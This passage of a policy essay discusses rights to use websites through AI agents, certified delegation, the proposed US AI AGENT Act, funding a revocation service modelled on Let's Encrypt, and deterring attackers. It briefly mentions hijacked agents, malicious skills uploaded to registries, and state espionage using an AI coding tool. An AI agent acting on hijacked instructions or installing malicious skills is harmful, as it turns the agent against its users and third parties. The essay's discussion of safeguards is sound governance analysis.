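Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that users should have a right to use websites through agents. If a café owner is entitled to buy cups from a website, sending an agent is only another way to do so, much like choosing a different browser. Websites already have to accept ad blockers and screen readers, which also change how people use them. The strongest part of the argument is that if a shop alone decides which agents are dangerous, it can present a commercial decision as a security measure. A shop profits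 from adverts and from customers who don't compare prices, so it has a reason to exclude an agent that ignores adverts and compares prices.

The best argument for platform control is that users can consent only to risks they bear themselves. The café owner can accept the risk that an agent will sometimes make a bad purchase, but not the risk that a hijacked agent will send other customers malicious messages. Zhang and Xu (2026) make this point with an economic model in *Delegation Rights*. If users have an unconditional right to delegate, agent companies bear only part of the harm their agents cause, so they invest too little in safety, just as the registry invested too little in vetting.

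In the model, platform control also has a drawback. If a developer spends a year making an agent work well with one marketplace, the marketplace can then threaten to block the agent unless the developer hands over most of the profit. Developers who expect this will invest less, and users will get worse agents.

Zhang and Xu propose a middle course called certified delegation. Agents that meet tests of security, revocability and record-keeping get protected access, and platforms may refuse those that don't. This does better than either extreme in their simulations, but they chose the values for illustration rather than estimating them from a real market. The scheme also depends on being able to certify which agents are safe, which is difficult when an agent's model, skills and memory keep changing.

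The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner formally introduced on 21 July 2026, would create something similar for large online platforms. It was still before a Senate committee when Davis Wright Tremaine described it. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), which summarises the June draft, sets out the process:

1. The agent's provider registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.
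2. A user authorises the agent, and the platform gives it access on the same terms as the user.
3. If the platform considers the agent a security threat, it can deny access. It must then publish its reasons and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days.
4. The provider can appeal to the FTC, which can also cancel the registration of providers that break the rules.

This order is sensible because the platform can stop an attack first and justify doing so later. Providers would have to follow users' instructions, keep records and avoid acting against users' interests. An agent could pass its authority to another agent only with the user's express consent. Each affected user would count as a separate violation, so a provider that harmed 1,000 users could face 1,000 penalties. This would give providers a strong incentive to take precautions.

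The bill fits self-hosted agents poorly. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it assumes consumers will get their agents from outside providers. A café owner who runs OpenClaw at home might have to register as a provider or do without protected access.

Pattison and colleagues would judge any restriction by three tests: whether it serves a legitimate aim, whether a milder measure would do, and whether its benefits justify its drawbacks. The banks' ban on shared passwords probably passes, since they can't control an agent that looks exactly like its owner. A permanent ban on all payments by agents would be harder to justify once a bank could offer, for example, a separate login limited to $200 a day and to payees the customer has approved.

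US banks have no settled duty to offer such a login. A 2024 rule would have made them share customer data through secure interfaces, but a court blocked its enforcement. The National Law Review reports that a revised version went for government review in August 2026. Open questions include who may represent a customer and whether banks may charge for access.

### Paying for shared infrastructure

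Certified delegation needs someone to issue credentials, publish revocations and maintain tests. These services are under-supplied because companies can benefit without contributing. Suppose a shared list of revoked agents and malicious skills costs $3 million a year and saves each of 10,000 companies $1,000. The total benefit is $10 million, but no company will spend $3 million to save $1,000, and each would prefer the others to pay.

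Let's Encrypt overcame a similar problem for websites. A website needs a certificate to set up an encrypted connection, and owners once usually had to buy one and install it by hand. In 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, began issuing certificates free and automatically, with support from sponsors such as Mozilla and Cisco. It reported that by February 2020 it served nearly 192 million websites with 13 staff and a yearly budget of about $3.35 million, or less than two cents per website. The share of page loads that were encrypted had risen from 58% to 81% in under three years. Browsers also contributed to this rise by warning users about unencrypted pages, which gave website owners a reason to want a certificate.

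A service like Let's Encrypt for agents could cheaply issue keys, publish revocations and distribute fingerprints of malicious skills, because software can do nearly all of this work. Checking identities would cost more. Let's Encrypt verifies only that an applicant controls a web address, so a fraudster with a fake shop can also get a certificate. If checking that a business is real cost $5, checking a million businesses would cost $5 million, more than Let's Encrypt's whole budget in 2020, and resolving disputes would add to the cost. Self-hosted agents lack such an issuer, and one that checked identities would need more money or help from institutions that already know who people are, such as banks and governments.

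Public funding suits the cheap, automated part because the sums are small by government standards and everyone can use the result. But the funding has to last. If a revocation service closed because its three-year grant ran out, agents that relied on it would either stop working or start accepting stolen credentials. A government that pays for the service should not be able to decide who gets a credential, since it could use that power against critics.

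Standards bodies can make separate systems work together, and the AI AGENT Act would have the US standards agency, NIST, identify or develop open protocols for delegation and revocation. But setting standards can be slow. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's standards for high-risk systems were due only in late 2026, and that this delay was a key reason for postponing the rules. Most members of the body that writes these standards come from industry, and the standard on accuracy sets no threshold for acceptable accuracy.

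Government procurement can give developers a reason to adopt a standard, which the standard alone does not. A government could buy only agents that sign their requests and stop within ten minutes of a revocation. Companies that build these features for a large customer will often include them in the version they sell to smaller ones, such as cafés. Governments could do this sooner than they could pass most new laws, but it would not affect free skills or developers who don't sell to governments.

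### Attackers beyond the law's reach

Legal penalties deter people only if a court can identify them, reach them and take something from them. An anonymous publisher who uploads a malicious skill from a week-old account may meet none of these conditions. Foreign companies that want access to a market are easier to reach and, unlike thieves, have a reason to comply with its laws. The AI Act applies to providers anywhere that sell in the EU, and South Korea's AI Basic Act requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative.

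Lawmakers can instead regulate the businesses that attackers rely on. EU law already makes many online marketplaces collect a trader's name, address and identity documents before the trader can sell to consumers. A registry of free skills probably falls outside this rule because it sells nothing. A similar rule for registries could let them choose between identifying a publisher and being liable for the harm that publisher's skills cause. In the earlier example, three malicious skills in every 1,000 cause $120,000 of harm to others, an average of $120 across all 1,000 skills. If a registry had to cover this harm for anonymous publishers, a $50 review of each of their skills would be worth paying for.

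State-backed attackers are the hardest to deter. The Chinese state-sponsored group that reportedly used Claude Code for espionage in 2025 lost its accounts, but its members are unlikely to face trial at home. A state can also pay for real companies, offices and staff, as the Russian influence campaign did with its front research centre, and these could pass an identity check. Duties to limit agents' access and report attacks quickly would still help, because they apply to the organisations that a state would attack.
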